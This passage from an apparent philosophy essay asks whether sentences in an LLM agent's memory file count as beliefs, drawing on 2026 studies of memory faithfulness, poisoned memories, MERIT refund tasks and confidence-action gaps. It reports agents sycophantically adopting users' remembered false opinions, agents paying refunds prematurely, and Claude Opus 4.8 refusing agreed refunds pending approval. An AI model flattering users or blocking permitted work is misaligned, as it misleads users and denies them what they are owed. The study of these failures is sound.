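Here A is something the agent might do, such as paying $40, s is the stored line, s′ is the edited line, and c is everything else the model receives. The shop has to run each version many times to estimate the probabilities, as it does when it deletes lines.

Suppose the shop changes "$40" to "$60" and runs each version 100 times on each of three tests, with the line always in the context. All the figures are invented.

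| Test | Response that fits $40 | Runs with this response, line says $40 | Runs with this response, line says $60 | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it says: the customer asks how much the refund is | "$40" | 98 | 1 | 0.97 |
| What it infers: the manager wants the total of this refund and two others, of $25 and $15 | "$80" | 91 | 3 | 0.88 |
| What it does: the customer asks for the money | A payment of $40 | 96 | 4 | 0.92 |

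The shop should also count how often the agent's responses fit $60 after the edit. If the agent stopped paying $40 and began paying random amounts, the edit would have disrupted its behavior without showing that it had been following the line.

In ordinary use, the program retrieves the line only some of the time. If it does so with probability r, and the edit changes nothing else, editing the line in the store has an effect of r × E. If the program retrieves the line for 70 out of 100 questions, the effect on payments is 0.70 × 0.92, or about 0.64. The effect is 0 if the program never retrieves the line (r = 0) or if the line is inert (E = 0). An engineer would fix the first problem by changing the search and the second by changing the model or the instructions.

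Editing a stored sentence can also reveal that it is redundant. Suppose the shop's standing instructions set $40 as the usual payment for a cracked shade. The agent says the payment is $40, reasons from that amount and pays it, as it would if it fully believed the refund line. But when the shop edits the line to $60, the agent still pays $40 in 85 of 100 runs. The line's effect on payments is then only 0.96 − 0.85 = 0.11, because the instructions produced most of the payments.

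If the shop changes the line about card refunds from "several working days" to "several months", by contrast, the agent may start telling customers to wait for months. In that case the original line was redundant, because the agent gave the right answer without it, but also powerful, because a false line would have led to a wrong answer. Or the agent may keep saying "several working days", because its weights override the line. The experiment by Sakib and Das suggests that either can happen, depending on the model.

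### Using the test to choose memories

Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, uses a similar test to decide which stored sentences an agent should receive. For each candidate sentence, his program gets three answers from the model: one without the sentence, one with it, and one with an altered version of it. It scores each answer against the correct one and calculates two differences:

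- Utility = score with the sentence − score without it
- Stability = score with the sentence − score with the altered version

The program keeps a sentence only if its utility is above zero and its stability is not below zero. Srivastava tested this on 87 questions about long conversations, with 491 stored sentences in total. The average utility was +0.307 for the 89 sentences that supported the right answer, −0.009 for the 348 irrelevant ones, and −0.033 for the 54 written to mislead the agent.

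The last figure doesn't show that the model mostly ignored the misleading sentences, because utility measures how much a sentence helps, and a sentence can control an answer without helping. With no memory, the agent succeeded on only 3.4% of the questions, so there were few right answers for a misleading sentence to spoil. A false sentence that replaces one wrong answer with another has zero utility, even though the agent has done exactly what someone who believed the sentence would do. Utility is therefore a poor measure of belief. The shop's test, whether the agent's conduct follows the content of the line, is a better one.

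The method also requires knowing the correct answer in advance, and Srivastava's program had access to labels that marked some sentences as harmful. He acknowledges that an agent in ordinary use would have to work out for itself which sentences are harmful.

The useful sentences had an average stability of only +0.027, which means that altering them hardly lowered the scores. The alterations may have left the important words in place, or the model may not have depended much on the exact content.

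### Records and lessons

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether agents depend on the content of their memories. The agents store and reuse two kinds of material from earlier tasks, while their weights stay fixed. Raw experience is a step-by-step record of what the agent saw and did in a task it completed. Condensed experience is a short lesson that a model has drawn from such records, for example that ambiguous search results call for a lookup of the exact name.

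Zhao and colleagues used four systems. ExpeL builds its memory before the test begins, while Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory keep adding to theirs as they work. G-Memory serves a team of agents, and ReasoningBank stores only lessons. The tasks came from nine benchmarks and included household chores in a text simulation, errands on websites, mathematics problems and factual questions. Zhao and colleagues report 13 language models in their abstract and 10 in their description of the set-up, though they name 13 there.

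They edited the memories in several ways:

- They emptied the records or the lessons and kept only the heading that introduced them.
- They replaced them with irrelevant material. One substitute lesson was "Art expresses human creativity and emotion."
- They shuffled the steps within a record.
- They corrupted a lesson by garbling some of its words.
- They replaced a lesson with filler, meaning strings of symbols such as "%$#&".

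Editing the records usually lowered success rates a lot. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the examples people had given G-Memory with irrelevant records, its success rate on household chores fell from 78.4% to 47.8% with Qwen3-235B. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in records that the agents had collected themselves reduced the success rate from 75.4% to 47.0%.

Editing the lessons usually made little difference. With filler in place of G-Memory's lessons, the Qwen3-235B agents still succeeded 77.6% of the time. On factual questions, ExpeL running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53 with its lessons intact and between 47 and 56 with edited ones. Larger models did better overall, but they were just as insensitive to the lessons' content.

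Perhaps the agents ignored the lessons because the records were more useful. ReasoningBank can test this because it stores lessons but no records. Removing the lessons made an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash do worse on all four groups of website tasks. The agent did about as well with corrupted text, irrelevant text or filler as with the original lessons, and sometimes slightly better.

The agent benefited from having lessons, but hardly at all from their content. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it was responding to superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text in that position. For representationalists like Fodor, a belief has to produce actions because of its content. If a lesson works equally well when its text is replaced with a row of symbols, it affects the agent's behavior but doesn't have the causal role of a belief.

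There are three reasons to be careful in applying these results to the refund line. First, some of the edits were mild. In the corrupted lesson that Zhao and colleagues print as an example, most of the words are intact, and a reader could still follow the advice. This objection doesn't apply to the filler.

Second, lessons of this kind are mostly advice, such as "perform a lookup for the exact name", and it isn't clear that advice can be true or false. The records describe what happened, so they are closer to beliefs about the world. Like a lesson, the refund line is a model's summary, but it states a particular fact, as a record does.

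Third, Zhao and colleagues define faithful use as a change in behaviour when the memory changes, but most of their results are success rates. If an edit turned ten successes into failures and ten failures into successes, the agent's behaviour would change in twenty tasks but its success rate would stay the same.

### Lessons that agents did follow

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, found that lessons can have a large influence on individual tasks. They collected 355 cases in which an agent failed a task with memory after solving it in all three of its attempts without memory. A language model then compared each failure with a successful run. It traced 184 of the failures (52%) to a stored item that the agent had followed, and it judged 70 of those items to be simply wrong. In one case, an agent failed a household task with a lamp after following a stored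 rule that the task was complete once the object was next to the lit lamp.

These classifications depend on the judgement of a language model, and chance accounts for some of the failures. When Lee and colleagues ran the agent again without memory, it failed on 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved. But the finding is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' success rates, because lessons that help with some tasks and hurt performance on others may make little difference on average.

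Zhao and colleagues give an example in which a user asked how much money, including shipping, to expect back for an order cancelled in 2022. Without lessons, the agent opened an order's details and reported $365.42. With lessons, it cited one that advised against opening the details when the total was visible, and reported $2,126.32 for a different order. The evaluation marked only the first answer as correct. That is questionable, because the second order is dated October 2022, while elsewhere in the paper an order with the same number as the first is dated May 2023. Either way, the lesson seems to have changed what the agent did.

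### Why agents might ignore what they retrieve

Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations for the weak effect of the lessons. The first is that many lessons are vague or don't fit the task. Some were outdated, but the agent followed them anyway, so those lessons were used.

Second, models give more weight to some parts of the context than to others. The researchers estimated each part's influence on the output of Qwen3-32B using gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input would change the output. The lessons had little influence at any stage of processing, the records had a moderate influence, and what the agent had just done in the current task had the most influence in the later stages. The refund line might likewise have little influence if it is one of ten retrieved lines above a long and angry conversation.

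The third explanation is redundancy. ExpeL answered 100 questions from each of two sets that require combining several facts, and got 62 right in one and 48 in the other. Under seven different edits to its records and lessons, it got between 63 and 65 right in the first set and between 43 and 47 in the second. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the weights already contained what the agent needed. But the agent got about half the questions in the second set wrong, so its weights didn't contain all the answers. Records of how it answered *other* questions may not have helped with these ones. Differences of a few questions out of 100 could also be due to chance.

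### Recalling a fact without using it

*We Are What We Remember* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between stating a stored fact and using it. It tests characters that talk with the same people over a long period, using conversations written from patterns in a month of real ones. Some tests ask about a fact directly. Others present a situation in which the fact matters but don't mention it. For example, someone who once asked a character to keep its distance might start a new conversation. The character passes if it keeps its distance, whether or not it mentions the request.

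| What the character could draw on | Direct questions it answered correctly | Situations in which it used the fact |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0% | 8.7% |
| Mem0 | 71.0% | 29.0% |
| MindMem, the system that Jia and colleagues built | 82.6% | 59.0% |
| The right memories, placed directly in the context | 96.7% | 50.7% |

The last row is the most informative because the character had the relevant sentence in front of it every time, so nothing in that row depends on retrieval. The character could nearly always state the fact, but used it in only about half the situations. The two percentages come from different sets of facts, so Jia and colleagues also looked at situations in which the character had answered every question about the same fact correctly. It used the fact in 55.6% of them.

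They also examined 100 of MindMem's failures. In 36, the program never put the relevant memory into the context. In the other 64, the memory was in the context but the reply didn't use it. Inert sentences were therefore more common than unretrieved ones in this sample, but the researchers chose fixed numbers of failures from each of five categories, so the proportions might be different overall.

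MindMem did better than the character with the right memories in its context because, before the character replies, a small model reads notes about the user, the character and their relationship, and writes down what the user might need now. A second model receives this along with the memories and writes the reply. When Jia and colleagues replaced the small model, which they had trained for this step, with a general one, the character used the fact in 41.9% of situations, down from 59.0%. So whether a stored sentence affects what an agent does seems to depend partly on whether something connects it to the present situation.

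Some of the gap may come from the scoring. A language model scored whether each reply used the fact, and its scores matched the majority of human judges on 80% of the replies they both scored. People also sometimes remember a fact and tactfully decide not to act on it. The scoring could only credit facts that affected the reply, so it would miss any that the character had considered and set aside.

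### What forgetting shows

People also have information that they fail to use. Suppose Maya runs into a former colleague and can't remember his name, although she recalls it an hour later. On another day she books a steakhouse for dinner with a vegetarian friend. She would have said immediately that the friend didn't eat meat if somebody had asked, but the fact didn't come to mind when she chose the restaurant. In both cases she would say "I forgot". The colleague's name is like a line that an agent stored but didn't retrieve, while the friend's diet is like the facts that Jia and colleagues' characters could state but didn't use.

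Representationalists have a good explanation of why the name came back to Maya, which is that she had it stored all along. They can also say that Tom believed there was a party but failed to retrieve the belief. But on their usual definition, a representation counts as a belief only if it is available for relevant reasoning, and being in the file isn't enough for that. In Smallville's scoring formula, recency can lower an entry's score by at most one point out of three, so an old entry can usually still reach the context if a question matches it closely enough. But if a shop's program searches only the last thirty days, a line from 31 days ago is still in the file and no question can retrieve it. Representationalists should say that this line isn't one of the agent's beliefs, just as a trace in Maya's brain that nothing could reactivate wouldn't be one of hers.

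Representationalists have to account for stored lines that the agent retrieves for some questions but not others. They can say that the belief is either there or not, and that only its accessibility comes in degrees. But they still have to say how accessible a line must be to count as a belief, and it is hard to see how they could do this without considering how the agent would respond in various situations, which is what dispositionalists consider from the start.

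For dispositionalists, it matters how much of the believer's pattern is missing. Maya's trouble with a name for one hour is a small exception to a pattern that otherwise holds. If she could recall it only when given the first two letters, Schwitzgebel would presumably say that she was somewhere between believing and not believing that this was his name. Forgetting often happens gradually in this way, and he regards gradual change as a problem for representationalists. A language agent with a growing log is a particularly clear example. The same line stays in its file, but newer lines displace it from the context more and more often. Counting the line as a belief for the whole period would hide the change that matters to customers.

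But the representationalists' description shows whether Tom needed better retrieval or new information, while his dispositions alone don't. The same is true of the two agents that each answered 70 of 100 questions correctly.

A stored sentence that has no effect, such as a false memory that a model received and disregarded, shouldn't count as a belief on either theory. The characters with the right memories in their context are harder to classify. A representationalist can say that they had the belief, since the sentence caused correct answers, but often failed to apply it. They pass Schwitzgebel's test for belief\* about direct questions but do poorly on his tests about using the fact elsewhere and drawing conclusions from it. I would say that Maya believed her friend was a vegetarian, because booking the steakhouse was a single lapse. If she made that mistake every second time, as these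 characters in effect did, it would be less clear whether she believed it.

When a line in an agent's memory file is redundant, dispositionalists don't need to know where the agent gets the information. An agent that reliably tells customers to expect their money in several working days, and plans accordingly, believes that refunds take that long. Representationalists have to decide whether the line is the belief or an extra copy of it. Editing the line helps here too. If the agent follows the edited version, the file determines what it believes. If not, the line is more like a diary entry stating that Paris is the capital of France, which the diary's owner would believe without it.

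### Fragmentation

A third answer, called fragmentation, is that an agent can believe something for some purposes and not for others. In 1982, David Lewis gave an example from his own life. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs were broken into fragments that came into action in different situations, never all at once.

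Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, give the example of Jack, whose neighbour in apartment 23-H is called Beatrice Ogden. When asked for the name of the person in 23-H, he tries to remember but can't. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H. If we say he believes that the person in 23-H is called Beatrice Ogden, we wrongly expect him to answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't, we wrongly expect him to answer neither.

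Elga and Rayo therefore describe a mind with an access table, which lists the information available in each kind of situation. For the shop's agent, part of the table might be:

| Situation | Relevant information available |
|---|---|
| The customer asks, "Where is the refund for order 4471?" | The refund is $40, and the customer prefers email to phone |
| The customer asks, "How much longer will this take?" | The customer prefers email to phone, and the warehouse is closed on Friday |

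*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021) represents each situation's information as a set of degrees of belief, and assumes that a rational agent does whatever has the best expected result according to the set for its current situation. Suppose paying a refund the shop doesn't owe costs it $40, and refusing one it does owe costs it $100 in lost business. If the agent's degree of belief that the shop owes the refund is p, the expected cost is 40(1 − p) dollars for paying and 100p dollars for refusing.

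With the refund line in the context, p might be 0.98. The expected cost is then $0.80 for paying and $98 for refusing, so the agent should pay. Without the line, p might be 0.05, and the expected cost is $38 for paying and $5 for refusing. If the agent can't search again, it should refuse. Both choices are reasonable given the information available at the time, even though the same agent makes them with the same file.

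Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, among others, object that an access table could become a long list of the things someone does. The shop could write a separate row for each of 100 wordings of the customer's question, and the table would then explain nothing. Elga and Rayo reply that the rows should be fine enough to capture most of the agent's dispositions and coarse enough to form a system. For a language agent, the rows could be based on the retrieval formula, with questions that resemble the refund line in one row and all other questions in another.

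Fragmentation is compatible with both theories of belief. Elga and Rayo say that their tables don't specify how information becomes available, and that the mind needn't have stored it in advance. They borrow a comparison with book buyers who care only that their books arrive quickly, not whether they come from a warehouse or are printed on demand. By this standard, the information about card refunds is available to the agent whether it comes from the file or the weights. A representationalist could add that the rows differ because the program retrieves different sentences, and a dispositionalist could treat the table as a summary of dispositions.

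*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another approach to limited access, which concerns how the mind processes its representations. Something like this distinction applies to language agents. When the program leaves the refund line out of the context, the agent's information is divided in the way Lewis described. When the line is in the context but the model doesn't use it, the division comes later, because the model has the sentence available but doesn't work out what follows from it. An access table could look the same in both cases.

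Access also explains how somebody can solve a puzzle without learning anything. Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people who get stuck already know that "dreamt" is a word and how to spell it, and when they find the answer, information they already had becomes available for a new purpose. The shop could do the same for its agent by making the program look up every line about a customer's orders before each reply, however the customer words the question. The agent would then find the $40 refund when she asks how much longer things will take, without anyone adding a sentence to the file.

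## Sentences that the agent's conduct contradicts

Suppose Daniel, who teaches engineering, sincerely says that women and men are equally intelligent. He knows the evidence and gets angry when a colleague disputes it. But he is mildly surprised when a woman solves the hardest problem in the class, he explains things to female students that he expects male students to know, and he gives the most demanding projects to men. Maya booked the steakhouse because she had forgotten for a moment that her friend was a vegetarian, but Daniel hasn't forgotten anything, and could give a talk on equality the same afternoon he hands out the projects this way.

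### What does Daniel believe?

*Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) discusses a similar example from Schwitzgebel. Juliet, a white professor with liberal politics, argues that no race is more beautiful than another, but in tests she reacts more warmly to pictures of people who fit conventional white standards. Schwitzgebel holds that people like Juliet and Daniel are in between believing and not believing what they say. Daniel talks and argues as a believer would, but he often differs from a believer in what surprises him and how he treats students. Schwitzgebel thinks there is nothing else to discover: "Once all the relevant dispositions have been made clear, the case is closed."

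Being in between is different from being unsure. Someone who was only 60% sure that the sexes are equally intelligent would hedge when a colleague disputed it, and Daniel doesn't hedge.

Schwitzgebel uses such cases against representationalism and calls the difficulty the Problem of Indiscrete Belief. If believing something means having a representation in the belief box, and the representation is either there or not, then Daniel either believes in equality or doesn't. The same difficulty arises if Daniel slowly comes to treat his students fairly over ten years, since it seems silly to ask on which day the representation went in.

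One reply is that Daniel has two contradictory beliefs, one that controls what he says and another that controls how he assigns projects. This explains why his conduct is so regular, which a bare list of dispositions doesn't. But Daniel would sincerely deny the second belief, and it is hard to say what its content is, because his conduct fits the belief that women are less intelligent, that men are better at engineering, or that men cope better with hard projects.

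Tamar Gendler offered another reply in 2008, when she introduced the word *alief* for an automatic, habitual response that can conflict with what a person believes. Her best-known example is a visitor who steps onto a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, believes it is safe, and trembles anyway. On this account, Daniel believes that the sexes are equal, and his surprise comes from an association that isn't a belief. The account fits the visitor better than it fits Daniel. Trembling is over in minutes, but assigning projects takes thought, and Daniel could give reasons for each choice. If any conduct that conflicts with someone's words can count as alief, sincere people can never be wrong about what they believe.

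Moore and Botterill reply that Schwitzgebel has misdescribed representationalism. A representation can be present without influencing everything a person does, since some mental processes may be unable to access it, or may access it only in certain circumstances. They also think that his examples of in-between belief vary and need different explanations.

| Example | What happens | Moore and Botterill's explanation |
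|---|---|---|
| An old friend's name | After twenty years you can't recall it, but you can pick it out of a list | The representation is stored but hard to access |
| Antonio | He feels sure in church that there is a higher power, but doesn't defend religion in debates | He has conflicting beliefs, which are active in different settings |
| Ben | He reads that a bridge is closed and tells his wife, then drives to it the next morning | In his tired state he fails to access the new belief, and an old belief or a habit takes over |
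| Juliet | She defends equality, but her responses favour conventional white beauty | A conscious belief is in tension with a state that only part of her mind can use |

These explanations suggest different remedies. A note on the dashboard would help Ben, but a note saying that all races are equally beautiful would not help Juliet.

Moore and Botterill then argue that the representationalist doesn't have to say what Juliet *really* believes. Having a representation is different from the whole person having a belief, and whether the person has the belief can be vague. So they need no rule for how much influence a representation must have before the person counts as believing it. This is a good answer to Schwitzgebel's original charge, but it gives up the simplest form of representationalism, on which having the belief just is having the representation in the box. Moore and Botterill and Schwitzgebel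 would all decline to say yes or no if asked whether Juliet believes in equality, but they still disagree about whether her dispositions are all there is to report.

Moore and Botterill also argue that conduct alone can't tell us which belief someone has contradicted. Socrates drank from the cup although he was certain that it held enough hemlock to kill him. They conclude that beliefs don't incline us to do anything in particular without other mental states, so most beliefs have no stereotype of their own. Schwitzgebel can reply that his stereotypes hold only if all else is equal. Even so, we have to know what else an agent is taking into account before we say that its payment contradicts its stored sentence.

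Suppose the refund line reads $40 and the agent pays $60. If the shop's instructions are to add $20 whenever a customer has waited more than three days, the agent is like Socrates, and nothing contradicts the line. If the agent paid $60 by default because that is the usual payment for a damaged lamp, the case resembles Ben's drive to the bridge. If another line in the file reads $60, the case resembles Antonio's. Only this last case involves two conflicting sentences, and researchers have studied it most directly.

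### Two amounts in one memory

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested whether agents act on what they remember. In their benchmark, MERIT, an agent deals with the same people and records over four to six sessions. In one session it learns a fact, such as the partial refund a customer has agreed to, and the user tells it not to act yet. In a later session the user makes a request that depends on the fact without repeating it. The agent then has to act, for example by issuing the refund or booking the right room, rather than answer a question about the fact. The tasks come from customer support, IT operations and personal assistance.

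Software checks that the fact does not appear in the later session's input and that the agent couldn't recover it with its tools. It counts a success only if the agent makes the right change during that session. Mishra and Mishra added this rule after agents in early runs paid refunds too soon, which made the later sessions look successful. Without memory, agents running on gpt-4.1-mini succeeded in none of the tasks that depended on earlier facts, but in 83% to 100% of the tasks that didn't. So when an agent with memory succeeds in a task that depends on earlier facts, the memory must have contributed.

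The hardest tasks involve a fact that changes. The customer and the agent agree on an amount and revise it in a later session, and the agent must then pay the latest amount. When memory entries were retrieved by embedding, the program put the current value into the context in 55 of these sessions, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them. An earlier version that searched by keyword did about as badly, so better search alone didn't help much.

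Mishra and Mishra's explanation, drawn from the agents' records, is that the program often retrieved the old value along with the new one, with nothing to show which was more recent. The agents then chose the old value, averaged the two, or asked. In the shop's case, the file might contain both "Refund agreed for order 4471: $40" and "Refund agreed for order 4471: $60", and the agent might pay $40, pay $50, or ask the customer which amount is right.

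These responses call for different verdicts, although MERIT counts them all as failures. An agent that asks has noticed the conflict and suspended judgement, as a sensible person would. An agent that pays $40 has used the old line as if it were current. An agent that pays $50 has acted on an amount that appears in neither line. An interpretationist might see this as hedging, but if the agent also said that $50 was the agreed amount, it would have a belief that matches no stored sentence. Mishra and Mishra don't say how often each response occurred, so we can't assume that the agent believed the wrong amount in all 25 failures.

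A representationalist can say that the agent has two contradictory beliefs, as Antonio does, and that either can determine what it does. This diagnosis is more plausible than it was for Daniel, because we can read both sentences. But it has trouble with another of Mishra and Mishra's results. When they gave the same model complete transcripts of the earlier sessions, it succeeded in 95% to 100% of the tasks with changed facts. The transcripts also contained the old value, but they came in order, so the agent could treat it as a record of what the refund used to be. A sentence about $40 can therefore be a belief about the past in one agent and a rival belief about the present in another, depending on what surrounds it. Representationalists can accept this, since they define belief by role, but they can't count the contradictions in an agent's mind by counting those in its file.

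The 55 sessions concerned different facts, so they can't show that the agent was in between believing and not believing any one of them. Dispositionalists might still describe it that way because it acted on the current value in 30 sessions. But it may have been wholly reliable about 30 of the facts and wholly unreliable about the other 25, in which case it had 30 ordinary beliefs and no in-between ones. Or it may have been only partly reliable about each fact. Telling these possibilities apart would require asking about the same refund many times in different words, which MERIT doesn't do.

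### Stores that overwrite

Mishra and Mishra then repeated the experiment with three models, using the same software to manage the memories each time. The table gives the percentage of successes on tasks with changed facts in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, in that order.

| Memory | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | gpt-4.1-mini (average of three sets of tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
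| Retrieval by embedding | 90, 95, 30 | 70, 45, 60 | 70, 38, 37 |
| A summary that a model rewrites after each session | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 90, 100 | 98, 80, 100 |
| A fact store that replaces old values | 100, 100, 70 | 100, 100, 90 | 93, 90, 90 |
| Complete transcripts | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |

Retrieval had the lowest score in every column, but its results varied the most. On three sets of customer support tasks, gpt-4.1-mini succeeded on 45%, 90% and 75% of the tasks. Anyone who had run only the second set would have concluded that the agent nearly always knew the current refund.

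If the store has replaced "$40" with "$60", the agent pays $60, says $60 and uses $60 in its sums, so on both theories it believes the refund is $60. Mishra and Mishra also tried combining the fact store with retrieval. In the first round of experiments, with gpt-4.1-mini, the combination did worse on changed facts than the fact store alone in all three kinds of task, because retrieval brought back the old values.

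However, a store that keeps one value can keep the wrong one. When Mishra and Mishra planted outdated records in the customer support memory at a rate of 30%, success fell by 25 percentage points with the combined store and by 20 with the fact store, though only the first result remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The model that filled the fact store accepted corrupted records that an earlier program with fixed patterns had rejected. An agent whose store kept the wrong value would have a consistent false belief. It would not hesitate or ask, as an agent that saw both amounts might, so the shop would find the error harder to notice.

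The study has several limits. Its tasks are synthetic and scripted. In the comparison of three models, Mishra and Mishra used only one version of each kind of memory, although their earlier experiments had shown that changing the version could alter the results a lot. They detected whether an agent had acted on a value by searching its commands for the value's exact text. A person who checked 100 cases agreed with the software in 93, and in the other seven the agent had used the value in a different format. The true figure may therefore be somewhat higher than 30 out of 55. That result also comes from a single small model from 2025. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, did better, but it still succeeded in only 75% of the customer support tasks with changed facts when it relied on retrieval. It succeeded in all of them with the fact store, the summary or complete transcripts.

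### The refund that Claude Opus 4.8 would not pay

Mishra and Mishra ran the same customer support tasks on Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model than any in the table. It succeeded in only 75% of them, even with complete transcripts. The agent failed the rest because it declined to pay amounts that it remembered and quoted. It objected that the record of the change "traces back only to my own confirmation messages", which had repeated what the customer said, and it asked for a supervisor to confirm the refund.

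This worry was reasonable, because a customer who wanted to cheat the shop might well raise the amount a little in each conversation and rely on the agent to confirm it. Mishra and Mishra suggest that safety training may have produced the behaviour, and they think it was arguably correct. They observed it in a single small test, and Claude Sonnet 5 paid without objecting.

Suppose the shop's agent does the same thing. The customer accepted a $40 refund but later wrote that it should be $60, and the agent replied "Noted, $60". The agent now says that its records show $60 but that it needs approval. It might believe any of the following, and the shop could find out which by asking more questions.

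| What the agent might believe | If the manager asks, "How much have we agreed to pay?" | If the manager says, "You don't need approval for refunds under $100" |
|---|---|---|
| The shop has agreed to pay $60, but I am not allowed to pay it yet | "$60" | It pays $60 |
| The customer asked for $60, and nobody with authority agreed | "$40. The customer wants $60" | It pays $40, or asks whether the shop accepts the change |
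| Someone agreed to an amount, but I can't tell which | "Either $40 or $60" | It asks which amount is right |

If the first row is correct, the agent is like Socrates. It fully believes that the refund is $60, and it declines to pay because of something else it believes. The agent's objection fits the second row better, since it concerned where the figure came from. On that reading, the agent does not believe the sentence "Refund agreed: $60", even though the sentence is in its records and the agent can quote it.

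Representationalists can say that the sentence functions as a quotation. In the earlier case, a line marked as a customer's claim became a belief when the agent used it as a premise. Here an unmarked line loses the role of a belief because the agent treats it only as evidence of what someone said. Representationalists must also locate the representation of what the agent does believe, which is that nobody with authority agreed. The agent may write this down while it considers the request, but no such sentence existed anywhere in its records the day before. So representationalists must say either that the agent formed the belief when the customer asked for the money or that the belief was somewhere in the model all along.

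Dispositionalists can say that the agent already believed it the day before, since it would have objected if somebody had asked it to pay. But it might also have replied "$60" to a casual question about the refund. The question and the request for money would then have supported different verdicts, and dispositionalists would have to decide which matters more. For a shop worried about fraud, the request for money surely matters more, but somebody who only wanted to know what figure the agent would give the customer would put more weight on the question.

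### Following a memory that the agent should doubt

Claude Opus 4.8 was wary of what a user had told it, but other agents follow a user's old opinions too readily. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this memory-induced sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. It usually arises when the user states an opinion in the current conversation, but an agent with a memory can also be swayed by an opinion the user gave months ago, even if the current question doesn't mention it.

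The researchers asked three models factual questions, with and without a remembered remark by the user that pointed to a wrong answer. For example, the question might be whether the Great Wall can be seen from space, and the memory might be that the user's school taught that it can. The remark lowered accuracy for all three models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and it gave the answer the remark suggested 52.3% of the time, up from 24.3%. Since the model often made the same mistake without the remark, the memory can account for the increase of 28 percentage points, but not for all of the wrong answers.

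Xiang and colleagues' benchmark includes a task on outdated memories, in which a user's preference changes and the agent must follow the current one. Suppose the customer on order 4471 once preferred email and later asked for phone calls. An agent that retrieves both remarks and sends an email fails in the same way as one that pays the old refund. They conclude that current memory systems often make agents more sycophantic, and that agents struggle to decide what to do with the memories they retrieve.

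An agent that says the Great Wall is visible from space may have come to believe it, or may only be agreeing with the user. The shop could test this by keeping the user's remark in the context and asking the agent to write for a different audience, for instance by drafting a fact sheet for astronauts. If the agent repeated the error there, a dispositionalist would have good reason to say that it believed the remark, at least while the remark was in its context. If it made the error only when answering the user, the better explanation would be that it was trying to please the user.

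The representationalist has to determine the content of the remembered sentence. "The user's school taught that the Great Wall is visible from space" is true, and the agent can believe it without believing anything false about the wall. The error comes when the model treats the user's opinion as a fact, and this happens in the activations, which we can't read as we can read the file. The editing test would show that the answer depends on the remark, but not whether the model accepted the claim or went along with it.

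### Stated confidence and action

In the cases so far, the agent's conduct contradicts a sentence in its memory. Researchers have also compared models' behavior with their stated confidence, which is closer to Daniel's case because no file is involved.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first measured each model's confidence that some future event would happen, both by asking for a figure and from the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. Then they told the model the odds on a prediction market and asked it to bet some of its $100 in line with its beliefs.

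Suppose the market price implies a 40% chance of an event and the model's stated confidence is 90%. A $1 bet on Yes returns $2.50 if the event happens, so at the model's confidence the expected return is 0.90 × $2.50 = $2.25. A $1 bet on No returns about $1.67 if the event doesn't happen, so the expected return is 0.10 × $1.67, or about $0.17. The model should therefore bet on Yes, and in general it should bet on Yes if its confidence is higher than the market's implied probability and on No if it is lower.

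Each model bet on the side that fitted its confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not. Misunderstanding betting doesn't explain this, since every model except Gemma chose the right side in each of four bets on a fair coin. The market's price is evidence and gives a model good reason to revise its confidence, but that should make the bet smaller without changing the side. A model that starts at 90% and moves part of the way towards a price of 40% should still bet on Yes.

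Pal and colleagues ran two more experiments:

- They gave the models trivia questions and a search tool that always returned the right answer, with instructions to use it only when unsure. Models generally searched more often when their confidence was low, but the relationship was moderate, and for some models and measures of confidence it was close to zero.
- They told the models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether they changed them. The models should have defended the answers they were confident about and given up the others. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini came closest to this, while the Gemini models did no better than much smaller ones.

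How accurately a model judged its chances of being right was only weakly correlated with its consistency (0.17, averaged over the experiments). Asking the smaller models to state their confidence after each answer made them more consistent when the researchers challenged them.

Pal and colleagues offer two explanations, and each suits one of the theories. The first is that the model has a real degree of confidence that guides its actions, but the methods for measuring it don't capture it well. Many representationalists would expect this. In its favour, the models mostly bet on the same side when given a more cautious goal than maximizing expected money, so something stable was guiding the bets. The second is that the model has no fixed confidence and produces each answer and each bet separately. Schwitzgebel would describe such a model as in between believing and not believing, and would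 not expect to find a hidden degree of confidence that settled what it believes. Pal and colleagues think both explanations are partly right.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found a smaller gap with a different method. They gave four models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had a certain condition. In a separate context, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. The researchers tested two things that should be true of almost anyone who acts on the probability they report, without assuming that the models had any particular goals, such as avoiding missed diagnoses.

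First, the model's action should give no information about the patient beyond the reported probability. In an invented example, a model reports a 30% chance of a condition for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the condition in 20 of the patients, of whom 14 (70%) have it, and not in the other 80, of whom 16 (20%) have it. The reported 30% matches the overall rate, but the model's decisions used information that its reports left out.

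All sixteen combinations of model and medical problem failed this test, most by a small margin. Knowing the action as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and by about 5% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting.

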